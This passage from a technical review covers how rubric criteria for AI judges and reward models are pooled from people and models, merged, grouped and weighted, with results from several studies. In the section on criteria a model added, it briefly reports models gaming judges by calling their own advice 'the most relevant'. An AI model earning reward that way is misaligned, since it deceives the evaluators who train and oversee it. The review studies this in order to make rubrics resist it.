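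In one experiment, models flagged duplicate criteria in several separate calls. Deleting everything that any call flagged also removed distinct criteria, while deleting only what all the calls flagged left duplicates in place. The extra calls did not consistently improve the rubrics.

Repeated criteria may help partly because the judge checks the same requirement more than once, which averages out some of its mistakes. A developer can get this benefit without duplicates by having the judge check each criterion several times. Duplicates also change how much each requirement counts toward the score, and it is better to set those weights deliberately.

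### Merging by meaning, with source tags

In *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead merged criteria by meaning. Their rubrics score sets of search results that a model will use to answer a question. For example, if the question is which of two magazines is older, one criterion is whether the set gives the founding year of both. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote criteria independently, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro merged them.

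The merging prompt instructs the model to include every valuable point from either list, without repetition, and lets it rewrite, split or join criteria. The model tags each result with its source, "a", "b" or both, and writes a short explanation of what it kept, merged or dropped. The prompt labels the two sources only "model_a" and "model_b", so the merging model can't favour a list because of its author's name.

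The merging model also has an easier task than a model that consolidates a whole rubric, because it handles only one of nine dimensions at a time, such as relevance or redundancy. For short-answer questions, GPT-5.1 wrote about 15 criteria and Gemini about 9 across all nine dimensions, so the model usually had to compare only two or three criteria at once. The merged lists averaged about 11 criteria. For research questions, the model merged lists of 21 and 10 criteria into one of 20.

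Three experts with doctoral-level training rated the criteria for 50 questions of each kind. They judged how well each criterion would separate good sets of search results from bad ones, and how much the ranking of the sets would change without it.

| Criteria from | Highly or critically useful for telling sets apart | Removal would change the ranking moderately or significantly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 45% |
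| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 53% |
| Merged by DeepSeek-V4 Pro | about 70% | about 77% |

These results do not really contradict those of Fu and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. The experts rated the criteria that were on each list, so deleting weak criteria raises the average rating even if some good ones are deleted too. Fu and colleagues measured whether the whole rubric picked the right answer, which also depends on which criteria are missing. DeepSeek also rewrote and filtered the criteria, so the improvement may come more from editing than from pooling. A fair test would compare the merged list with GPT-5.1's list edited by DeepSeek but not merged with any others.

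Provenance tags record who proposed each criterion. If a criterion turns out to be wrong, the developer can use its tag to look for similar mistakes in that contributor's other criteria. Tags also show whether support for a criterion comes from two specialists or from two models that tend to agree anyway. They can reveal a one-sided merge, such as one that keeps nine tenths of one model's unique criteria but only a third of a specialist's.

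The model that merges the lists usually writes the tags too, so the tags need checking. A simple program can confirm that every original ID appears either in a tag or in a list of deletions with reasons. This would catch a criterion that was dropped without a record, but not a wrong tag.

### How merging goes wrong

Merging can easily lose nuance because most instructions for it allow criteria to be combined even when their meanings differ somewhat. The prompt in *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging which of two pieces of code people prefer, treats a new criterion as redundant if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning. It also excludes a criterion that only narrows or broadens an existing one. This keeps the list short, but experts often contribute by making an existing criterion more specific. If the list already included "discusses the cereal's sugar content", this rule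 would exclude the dietitian's limit of 20% of the daily value for added sugar.

If a merging rule keeps the first version of a duplicated criterion, the order of the lists matters. When a vague criterion comes before a dietitian's more specific version, the rule rejects the dietitian's. Experts' lists should therefore go first, or the editor should compare both versions and keep the more specific one if it is correct.

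Some prompts are designed to make the merged criteria less specific. *PReMISE* prompts the model to generalise the common quality of a group of criteria, "abstracting away specifics", while keeping the result specific enough to use. *BoRP* (2026) combines three drafts of a scoring standard by extracting what they have in common and removing "overly one-sided descriptions". This makes sense for a standard that has to apply to many different conversations, where a reference to a Python error would be useless. In a rubric for one question, however, the one-sided descriptions may be what the specialists were meant to contribute.

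Criteria that seem to contradict each other are especially likely to be merged into vague wording. For example, a model might merge "says that this is not a diagnosis of cancer" and "says that the result does not rule out cancer" into "explains what the result means for the patient's cancer risk". The two original criteria are compatible, and a good reply should meet both. But a reply could meet the merged criterion by saying only one of these things, or something quite different.

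When two criteria contradict each other, deleting both avoids a vague compromise but can remove an essential requirement. Fu and colleagues tested a consolidation prompt that required this. If one role had asked for a list of all NASDAQ companies and another had wanted the reply to admit that this is impractical, the model would have had to delete both criteria. In the biopsy example, it would have had to delete the pathologist's warning along with model B's false reassurance. An expert should resolve contradictions over facts, and the people who wrote the criteria or whoever is responsible for the product should resolve those over preferences.

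The merging model's preferences can also shape the final list, because the model chooses which wording to keep and which criteria are relevant. *RubricHub* (2026), for instance, uses a model to check every criterion against the user's request while merging two rubrics. This check could remove a good criterion about something the user forgot to mention, such as the missing interest rate in the savings question. The risk increases if the same model is also used for other tasks. In Jiang and colleagues' work on search results, DeepSeek-V4 Pro also served as the judge, so any preference it had could affect both the criteria and the scores.

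Merging the lists twice, with two different models or with the lists in the opposite order, can reveal this kind of bias. Wherever the results differ, the decision depended on the model or the order, and a person should make it instead. Two models with the same bias will still agree, so the reviewer should also read the deleted criteria, starting with those that only one person proposed.

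## Grouping and weighting the merged criteria

After the criteria are merged, someone has to group them and decide how many points each is worth. These decisions affect each other, because five low-weight criteria about layout can together outweigh one about medical accuracy.

### Grouping by hand

Researchers often group short texts by open coding, creating the categories as they read instead of starting from a fixed list. Several coders read the criteria independently and give each one a short label. They then discuss where their labels differ and agree on a shared set with definitions. Finally, they combine related labels into sub-themes, and sub-themes into broader themes. Szymanski and colleagues used open coding to identify the topics they counted, such as follow-up questions and visual formatting.

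In the biopsy example, one coder might label "says that a repeat biopsy may be needed" as a medical fact, and another might label it as a next step. They could settle this with a rule that anything the patient should do or expect is a next step. The six merged criteria would then form three groups:

- meaning of the result: the reason for an inconclusive sample, the warning that it does not rule out cancer, and the opening statement that it is not a diagnosis;
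- next steps: the repeat biopsy and the talk with a doctor;
- plain language: the explanation of medical terms.

A model can do some of the grouping. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), experts who graded a model's labels for interview passages found them clear and relevant, but weaker at capturing implied meaning and at providing material for themes. People should therefore at least check the themes, since the connection between two criteria may only be implied. For example, a criterion against intermittent fasting and one about asking for someone's dietary history might both reflect a concern for safety, although they share no words.

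### Grouping by machine

A program that groups criteria needs a measure of how similar they are. It can compare their wording using embeddings, or it can compare the scores that the same answers receive on each criterion. The second method groups two criteria if every answer scores nearly the same on both, even if their wording is different.

*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* groups criteria by their scores. Its data are 4,210 comments that surgeons made to trainees during robot-assisted operations, such as "open the jaws, and sweep down". The method had five steps:

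1. Five separate GPT-4o sessions received the same instructions and different random samples of 50 comments. Each proposed five or six criteria, for a total of 27.
2. GPT-4o scored every comment from 1 to 5 on each criterion.
3. A program calculated the correlations between the criteria's scores and clustered criteria with similar patterns.
4. The researchers chose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which is high when items are close to the rest of their own cluster and far from other clusters. It peaked at six.
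5. GPT-4o wrote one name and one definition for each cluster.

| Final criterion | Original criteria in the cluster | Runs that proposed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 16 | 5 of 5 |
| Encouragement | 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Timeliness | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Reflection | 1 | 1 of 5 |

Grouping by name would have given a different result. All five runs proposed a criterion called clarity, but the scores for four of these criteria were so similar to those for actionability that they joined its cluster. Two criteria called promptness ended up in different clusters.

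The size of the largest cluster may be partly due to the clustering method. Single linkage joins two clusters as soon as one item in the first is similar enough to one item in the second, so it can group items that have little in common. The actionability cluster also contained relevance and trainer engagement, but its final definition mentions only clear, specific steps. The six definitions covered 61.3% of the terms in the original criteria, so some content was lost.

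To test the criteria, the researchers used the scores to predict how people reacted to each comment. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the predictions rank a comment that got the reaction above one that did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Reaction | Single runs, lowest to highest | Average of the runs | Consolidated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee changes what they are doing | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
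| Trainee acknowledges the comment aloud | 0.62 to 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Trainer then approves | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Trainer then disapproves | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The consolidated criteria beat the average run on all four reactions, and the best run on three. The number of criteria does not explain this, because each run had about as many as the final set. The lead over the best run was only 0.01 to 0.03, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would be best.

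All five runs used the same model, so this experiment tests only whether consolidation reduces the randomness of a single draft. It can't show whether different models, or people and models, complement each other.

Another comparison in the same study comes closer to a mixed rubric. Experts had sorted the comments by content into categories such as praise and criticism. These categories alone predicted changes in the trainee's behaviour with an AUC of 0.70, the model's criteria alone reached 0.75, and the two together reached 0.78. The two sets therefore contained partly different information, although the experts' categories were meant to describe the comments, not to judge their quality.

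The study also shows that keeping only popular criteria can discard useful ones. A rule requiring support from three of the five runs would have removed timeliness and reflection. But timeliness had the strongest association with trainees changing their behaviour (a rate ratio of 1.24, just ahead of 1.22 for actionability), and reflection had the strongest with spoken acknowledgement (1.34). A rate ratio above 1 means that the reaction becomes more common as the score rises. However, timeliness was hard to judge, perhaps because the two human raters had only a transcript. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.44 for timeliness, compared with 0.67 to 0.79 for the other criteria.

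### Double counting

Grouping changes how much each aspect of quality counts. In a plain average of all 27 surgical criteria, the 16 in the actionability cluster would make up 59% of the score, whereas actionability makes up one sixth in the final set.

Double counting means rewarding the same property more than once. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for correct medical content and 2 points each for using headings, dividing the reply into labelled sections, and being easy to scan. A correct reply in plain paragraphs scores 5/11 (0.45), while an incorrect reply with a good layout scores 6/11 (0.55). If an editor merges the three layout criteria into one worth 2 points, the correct reply scores 5/7 (0.71) and the incorrect one 2/7 (0.29).

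*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives two tests for redundant criteria. An editor can ask whether separate criteria provide different information or reward the same property twice. The editor can also imagine removing one of them. If that would change the points but not what the rubric checks, the criterion is redundant. Criteria that depend on each other can still be distinct. For example, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but code that compiles can still fail them.

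Scores on different criteria can be correlated without the criteria being redundant, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria that were meant to be separate had correlations of 0.45 to 0.74, averaging about 0.60. The paper concludes that the criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities. Even so, each criterion added information to the decision to accept or reject a report.

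If an editor leaves near-duplicates in the rubric, adjusting the weights can reduce the harm they do. The table applies several weighting methods to one hypothetical example, in which two contributors proposed the correctness criterion and one proposed each layout criterion. Scores on any two layout criteria have a correlation of 0.9, and layout scores are unrelated to correctness scores.

| Method | Weight on correctness | Weight on layout |
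|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per criterion | 25% | 75% |
| Correlation-aware weights | 36% | 64% |
| One point per contributor's vote | 40% | 60% |
| Importance labels (5 points and 2 points) | 45% | 55% |
| Equal weight per category | 50% | 50% |
| Merging the layout criteria, then importance labels | 71% | 29% |

Giving each group equal weight prevents repeated criteria from adding weight, but it makes a criterion's weight depend on how the criteria are grouped. In the biopsy rubric, the explanation of medical terms is the only criterion in its group, so it would receive a third of the points. If the coders combined the two medical groups, the explanation criterion would receive half, even though nobody had decided that plain language mattered more.

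Importance labels reflect what contributors care about, but people and models can overuse the top label. In the multi-role rubric that Fu and colleagues show for the NASDAQ question, seven of the nine criteria have the top weight of 3, compared with three of nine in the single evaluator's rubric. When nearly every criterion has the top weight, the weighting is close to equal. If each contributor had a fixed number of points to divide among all the merged criteria, giving more to one would leave fewer for the rest.

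Voting on criteria has the same problems as keeping only the popular ones. It should also happen after merging, because otherwise different versions of the same requirement can split the vote.

Splitting a criterion can also cause double counting. The criteria for the repeat biopsy and the reason for an inconclusive sample should share the original 5 points, unless the pathologist wants to double their combined weight.

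### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, developed a method that splits broad criteria, filters the results and sets weights that take correlations into account. They call it Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). It works as follows:

1. A model reads the task and eight sample answers, then proposes an initial rubric.
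2. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that favour answers from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those from a stronger one, GPT-4o.
4. A model removes criteria that contradict existing ones or overlap with them by about 70% or more in meaning.
5. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, and a program then sets the weights.

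The weights come from an upper limit on the probability that the rubric picks the worse of two answers:

P(error) ≤ exp(−(wᵀμ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

Here w is the list of weights, and μ lists each criterion's "edge", or how strongly it tends to favour the better answer. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each criterion's errors vary and how much the errors of different criteria vary together. More total edge lowers the limit, and shared errors raise it, much as averaging helps less when contributors are correlated.

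The weights that minimise the limit are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but calculating μ requires knowing which answers are better. Shen and colleagues avoid this by using

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2)**1**

where **1** is a list of ones. This is called whitening. It transforms the scores so that they are no longer correlated, then gives the transformed scores equal weight. The program can estimate Σ from the rubric's scores on ordinary answers, without human preferences.

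Whitening only partly corrects double counting. In the layout example, if all the scores vary equally, each layout criterion gets a weight of 1/√2.8, or 0.60, compared with 1 for correctness, so the three together still outweigh correctness by 1.79 to 1. Even three near-perfect copies of one criterion would have a combined weight of about √3, or 1.73. The method therefore needs the filter for overlapping criteria.

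The formula also does not account for how much a requirement matters. For uncorrelated criteria, it weights each criterion by the inverse of the standard deviation of its scores, so a yes-or-no criterion that 95% of answers meet gets 2.3 times the weight of one that half of them meet. The extra weight could suit a criterion that requires an essential safety warning, but a criterion for correct spelling would get it too. And because the program estimates Σ from the scores, it can reduce the weight of two criteria that agree only because good answers score well on both.

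Shen and colleagues tested the method on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and on about 10,200 pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which records human preferences. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct or preferred answer.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
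| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, weights set by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

A naive rubric can be worse than none. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with one it wrote from the task alone. Ties may again explain why the lower figure is below 50%.

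Most of the recovery came from the sample answers, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 23.9 points. Splitting and filtering added 3.2 points, and whitening added another 3.3 over equal weights. Whitening beat weights set by a model by only 0.9 points on JudgeBench, or about three pairs, and by 1.1 points on the much larger PPE dataset, so its advantage is probably real but small.

Accuracy also depended on the source of the sample answers. With whitened weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 73.3% when the samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with Gemini alone and 62.3% with GPT-4o alone. The gain over GPT-4o alone could come from using a second model family, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the stronger model and may have provided better examples.

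Repeatedly splitting criteria can produce a rubric that gives too little weight to what the user asked for. One user wanted a sales email for a service that speeds up websites, and asked for it to be as short as possible. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words, and the final rubric had 30. Two of the 30 concerned search-engine rankings, two concerned tailoring the email to the recipient's business, and others asked for case studies, statistics and technical details, so an email that met them all could hardly be short. Only one criterion was mainly about brevity, so with equal weights, brevity's share of the total weight fell from 14% to 3%.

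Whitening seems most useful when lists of criteria become long. When Shen and colleagues let the process continue until 20 rejections, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but hardly changed with whitened weights, at 73.1%.

### Does a more elaborate structure help?

*From Structure to Validity*, published in October 2026, uses 1,500 tasks from HealthBench and RubricBench to separate the effects of grouping and weighting. In one experiment, a model either wrote a flat list of criteria or built a tree by dividing general aspects of quality into narrower criteria. According to one judge, the trees covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria and the flat lists covered 52.2%. According to another, the figures were 43.9% and 42.1%.

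The tree took more model calls, so the researchers also generated flat lists the same number of times. These covered 56.8% and 41.1%, only slightly less than the tree. But the researchers averaged the lists' results instead of pooling their criteria. A pooled list would have covered at least as much as any single list, and might have matched or beaten the tree.

Grouping criteria can also help a judge interpret them. In another experiment, researchers edited correct answers to violate known criteria, and judges had to identify exactly which criteria each answer violated. The table shows the results for answers with violations in several groups.

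| How the judge used the groups | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 23.9% | 40.6% |
| Checked only criteria in groups that seemed to have a problem | 16.4% | 38.5% |
| Checked every criterion, with its group headings shown | 28.2% | 41.9% |

Skipping groups is risky because one wrong skip hides every violation in that group. Group headings provide useful context, such as whether "mentions the risks" refers to a treatment or to its alternatives. Replacing them with headings from unrelated groups usually lowered accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from a longer prompt.

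Changing how the scores were added up made less difference. With the same criteria and verdicts, a flat rubric with importance scores from 1 to 5 picked the preferred answer 73.2% of the time with DeepSeek as the judge and 73.0% with Llama. Compared with the flat rubric, whitening changed these figures by −1.0 and +0.3 points, and adding up the scores group by group lowered them by 0.6 and 1.7 points. Whitening could still help with long, repetitive rubrics, but improving the criteria is likely to help more than changing how their scores are combined.

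The researchers used these results to design ARTS-Hybrid, which builds a tree but scores only the criteria at the ends of its branches. At each split, a model rejects sets of criteria that are unclear, irrelevant or redundant. Two judges then apply the remaining sets to six answers of varying quality. The method favours sets whose scores differ between answers but agree between judges, and it penalises criteria that rank the answers the same way. Finally, a model gives each criterion an importance score directly, so the shape of the tree does not affect the criterion's weight.

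ARTS-Hybrid had the highest accuracy on five of six benchmarks, but on JudgeBench it scored only slightly higher than a judge without a rubric (64.3% versus 63.1%). The method needs to check what the criteria mean, because a criterion can separate answers consistently and still have little to do with the task. Without that check, accuracy on one chat benchmark fell from 64.3% to 50.4%.

### Who should set the weights?

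A weight can represent how much a requirement matters, or how much meeting it reveals about the overall quality of an answer. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, separate the two. Their method borrows from exam statistics and models the probability that an answer meets a criterion as

P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Here z is the answer's quality, b is the criterion's difficulty, a is how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The method estimates the quality that best explains all the verdicts, given a starting assumption about how quality varies, and uses this estimate as the training reward. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

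A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on ordinary points, based on one training run each. The method assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known, so near-duplicate criteria would still count as separate evidence. It also can't determine what quality should mean or which requirements are essential.

Importance is a judgement that someone has to make, and the choice of person affects what the rubric rewards:

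- **Experts** are best placed to weight facts and safety. But they may undervalue clarity, and the clinicians who reviewed computer-generated notes agreed only moderately on importance.
- **Lay users** know what they can understand and use, but may not recognise a dangerous omission.
- **Models** are cheap and can weight thousands of rubrics. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) warns that developers tune many of them on lay users' preferences, so their weights may reflect general taste more than expertise.
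- **Statistics** avoid arguments over importance but can bring in other preferences. RRD's filter, for instance, assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. Shen and colleagues recommend turning it off where people may prefer caution, brevity or a refusal.

For a biopsy rubric, pathologists should probably weight the criteria for medical content, and former patients should weight the criteria for language and tone. Someone responsible for the product then has to decide how much each group of criteria counts. If every acceptable reply must meet a requirement, such as not telling a patient that they are free of cancer when nobody knows, that requirement works better as a condition for passing than as a heavily weighted criterion that other points can offset.

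Averaging all the proposed weights together favors whichever source type, human or model, has more contributors. If two pathologists each give the repeat biopsy 5 points and six models each give it 1, the average is 2. Averaging within each source type first and then between the two gives 3. Neither figure is automatically right, and if the pathologists have a medical reason that the models missed, the weight should stay at 5.

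Before trying to resolve a disagreement about weights, a developer can score a sample of answers with each set of weights. If the ranking stays the same, the disagreement hardly matters for choosing between those answers. If it changes, the experts can read the answers that switched places and say which they consider better and why.

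## Whether pooled rubrics draw finer distinctions between answers

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether mixed rubrics separate answers better. In such a test, several people and several models would write criteria for the same questions. Researchers would then build a human-only, a model-only and a mixed rubric and check how well each ranks the same answers, but the available studies each cover only part of this design.

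Szymanski and colleagues collected criteria from experts, lay users and models but did not use them to score answers. *RubricBench* applied human-written and model-written rubrics to the same pairs of answers but never combined the two. *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of research questions from 75 fields, combines two lists of criteria, one based on published surveys by human researchers and the other on the question alone. A model removes duplicates and ranks the rest by importance, which leaves about 7.5 criteria per question. But a model wrote both lists, so only their source material differs. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* recommends keeping human-written and model-written rubrics separate, with cheap model-written rubrics for routine checks and clinicians' rubrics for checking the model-written ones.

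A fair test would also need an independent standard of quality. Many studies of generated rubrics use an expert-written rubric as the standard, which would favour the human-only rubric.

### Adding a model's criteria to human-written ones

The closest thing to a direct test comes from reinforcement learning. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) address the problem that a rubric written before training can't anticipate every difference between answers. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds a detail about acids that the user doesn't need, but both get full marks.

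Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training:

1. The model in training answers a question several times, and so does a control model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous training step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and writes criteria for differences that the existing rubric does not cover. It has to base each new criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge.
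3. A model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers on the human-written and new criteria together, and the scores become the reward.

The training algorithm rewards each answer relative to the others for the same question, by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation. If every answer has the same score, the model learns nothing from that question, so better training results are indirect evidence that a rubric separates answers well.

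Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,500 everyday requests, which averaged 10.4 human-written criteria each, and separately on 1,864 science and mathematics problems, which averaged 18.0. The table's "human criteria" columns give scores on new questions graded with only human-written rubrics. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give the percentage of comparisons that the trained model's answers win, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

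| Rubric used in training | Everyday: human criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Science: human criteria | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Model-written | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus generic criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
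| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs (original model as control) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs (previous step as control) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Adding criteria from pairs improved every result in the table. The gains on AlpacaEval were the largest, at up to 8.6 points, but they fall to between 2.4 and 3.5 points after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably explain much of the improvement. The gains of about 2 points on human-written criteria are smaller but more convincing, because o3-mini had added nothing to the rubrics for those questions.

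How the model found its criteria mattered more than simply adding them. A fixed set of generic criteria lowered the everyday score by 1.6 points. Criteria drawn from single answers raised that score but lowered the results on Arena-Hard and GPQA. Comparing two answers requires the model to name a difference between them, and a criterion can separate the answers only if it captures a difference.

The experiment lacks two comparisons that would show whether the improvement comes from mixing human and model criteria. Rezaei and colleagues did not expand the model-written rubric with criteria drawn from comparing the pairs, and that rubric might have improved just as much. They did not have a second person compare the pairs, and that person might have added better criteria than o3-mini did. Each mixed rubric also included criteria from only one model.

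Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a mathematical limit on the damage from missing criteria:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × Σ|w_missing|

Here g_U is the change training would make to the model if the rubric were complete, g_R is the change it makes with the actual rubric, and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how strongly the model's choice of answers responds to changes in its settings. If the missing criteria are worth 10 points and the additions recover 4, the limit falls by 40%. But the formula assumes that every criterion on the list belongs there and has the right weight, so it supports better coverage but doesn't account for the harm a bad addition can do.

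### What the model added

Rezaei and colleagues also had a model sort the additions into themes. Common themes included practicality (8.3%), resistance to gaming (7.7%), clear organisation (6.6%), causal reasoning (6.2%) and the handling of uncertainty (5.0%). Gaming means earning points without giving a better answer. Earlier researchers had seen models learn to praise their own advice as "the most relevant", which can fool a judge. People who write a rubric in advance are unlikely to think of this trick, so a model that tracks how the answers change has an advantage here.

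The additions were less impressive on a chemistry question, which asked for an economical way to make a particular compound from glyoxal. The human-written rubric had 20 criteria, including a valid step to form a six-membered ring and a 10-point penalty for a geometrically impossible molecule. One version of OnlineRubrics added 13 more. Most were general, such as requiring plausible reactions, concise writing and no switching between languages. Several repeated human criteria, such as using glyoxal as the starting material, naming chemicals correctly and covering the hazards of each step.

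The 13 additions were worth 43 points, compared with 51 for all the positive criteria in the human-written rubric. Nearly half of the available points came from the model, although most of the distinctions between sound and unsound chemistry came from the human criteria. For the other version of the method, the paper's example lists criteria about neurons under the same chemistry question. This is probably a mistake in the figure, but a person should check for errors of this kind before using such criteria.

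### Pooling several drafts from one model

Tkachenko and colleagues measured discrimination more directly by comparing how generated and expert-written rubrics ranked eight answers, each from a different model. In their merging test, pooling all the criteria from five GPT-5.1 drafts raised the average correlation between the rankings from 0.364 to 0.402 but made the rubric five times as long. Selectively adding and pruning criteria raised it to 0.428, with less than a third as many criteria as pooling.

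The table shows the correlation on each benchmark, with the number of criteria in brackets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best draft | Five drafts pooled | Selective adding and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench (finance, consulting, physics) | 28 | 0.345 (23.6) | 0.391 (119.2) | 0.424 (41.9) |
| ACE (consumer advice) | 80 | 0.352 (19.4) | 0.387 (96.0) | 0.385 (25.0) |
| PRBench (finance, law) | 656 | 0.421 (21.3) | 0.462 (107.3) | 0.516 (38.8) |
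| HealthBench | 1,704 | 0.339 (17.9) | 0.367 (90.2) | 0.388 (23.4) |

Pooling beat the best draft on all four benchmarks. Selectively adding and pruning criteria clearly beat pooling only on PRBench and HealthBench, because the other two benchmarks have too few tasks to show a difference of this size. On ACE the two methods tied, but the pooled rubric was almost four times as long as the selective one.

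Pooling helped here because it averaged out noise. Tkachenko and colleagues changed none of the criteria and reused the verdicts from the five separate drafts, so the pooled score is a weighted average of the drafts' scores. If two answers score the same on every draft, their pooled scores are also the same.

This also makes it possible to estimate how far more pooling could go. If each draft's scores have correlation c with the experts' scores, and any two drafts have correlation r with each other, the average of n drafts has a correlation with the experts of

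c / √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

The average draft correlated at 0.359 with the experts. For five drafts to reach 0.402, r has to be about 0.75. Even an unlimited number of drafts would then reach only about 0.415 (0.359 / √0.75), less than the 0.428 from selective adding and pruning. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes ordinary correlations and equally variable scores, while these are rank correlations averaged over tasks.

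More varied contributors could do better. Five contributors who were each as accurate as a GPT-5.1 draft, but whose scores correlated at only 0.4 with each other, would reach about 0.50. This is the best argument for mixing people and different models, but nobody has measured that correlation in a mixed group.

The first round of adding and pruning shows which new criteria were useful:

| Step | Correlation with experts | Criteria |
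|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Add missing criteria from the other four drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Add requirements from the request | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Add criteria for flaws in deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Add criteria for gaps in answers that meet the whole rubric | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Prune | 0.408 | 26.7 |

The largest gain came from looking for answers that the rubric would wrongly reward. A model wrote bad answers whose faults the rubric might miss, a reviewer who could not see the rubric listed the answers' faults, and another model call turned any that the rubric didn't cover into criteria. This added only 3.7 criteria on average but raised the correlation by 0.026, whereas adding 3.3 criteria from the other drafts had lowered it slightly. In the next step, a model wrote an answer that met every criterion, and a reviewer listed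 what was still missing.

Pruning then removed 4.3 criteria and raised the correlation by another 0.013. So the longer list covered more, but some of its criteria made the ranking worse.

One HealthBench question shows how that can happen. The user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend who has eaten peanuts, has a swelling throat and can hardly breathe. The best draft had a correlation of 0.61 with the physicians' rubric. Adding four criteria from the other drafts lowered it to 0.42. Three of the four were prohibitions, such as not inventing details about the friend's medical history, and an answer can meet these by saying very little. Pruning removed several prohibitions, including some from the original draft, and the correlation rose to 0.93. With only eight answers, a few changes in rank can shift the correlation a lot, so the exact figures matter less than the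 reason they changed.

One deleted criterion required that the answer not reassure the user that they can manage the situation safely at home. That requirement is important, but it hardly separates today's models because even a weak answer meets it. If a later model gave such reassurance, the pruned rubric would have no criterion specifically against it. A developer who prunes a rubric to draw finer distinctions between answers should therefore keep a separate list of safety requirements.

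Tkachenko and colleagues did not prune the pooled rubric, so their test can't show how well pooling followed by pruning would work.

### Pooling drafts from different models

*RubricHub*, a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, pools criteria from different model families. Models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each write a list of criteria, and a model merges the lists. To make the rubric harder, a model then analyzes two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional rather than just good.

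To measure the effect of each step, the researchers trained Qwen3 14B with rubrics from successively longer versions of the process and tested it on two medical benchmarks:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Plus writing principles and a sample answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Plus lists from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
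| Plus harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Pooling several models' lists of criteria added 1.2 points on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other. Better instructions for a single model added about twice as much. On HealthBench, the harder criteria added as much as pooling did, and on LLMEval-Med they added considerably more.

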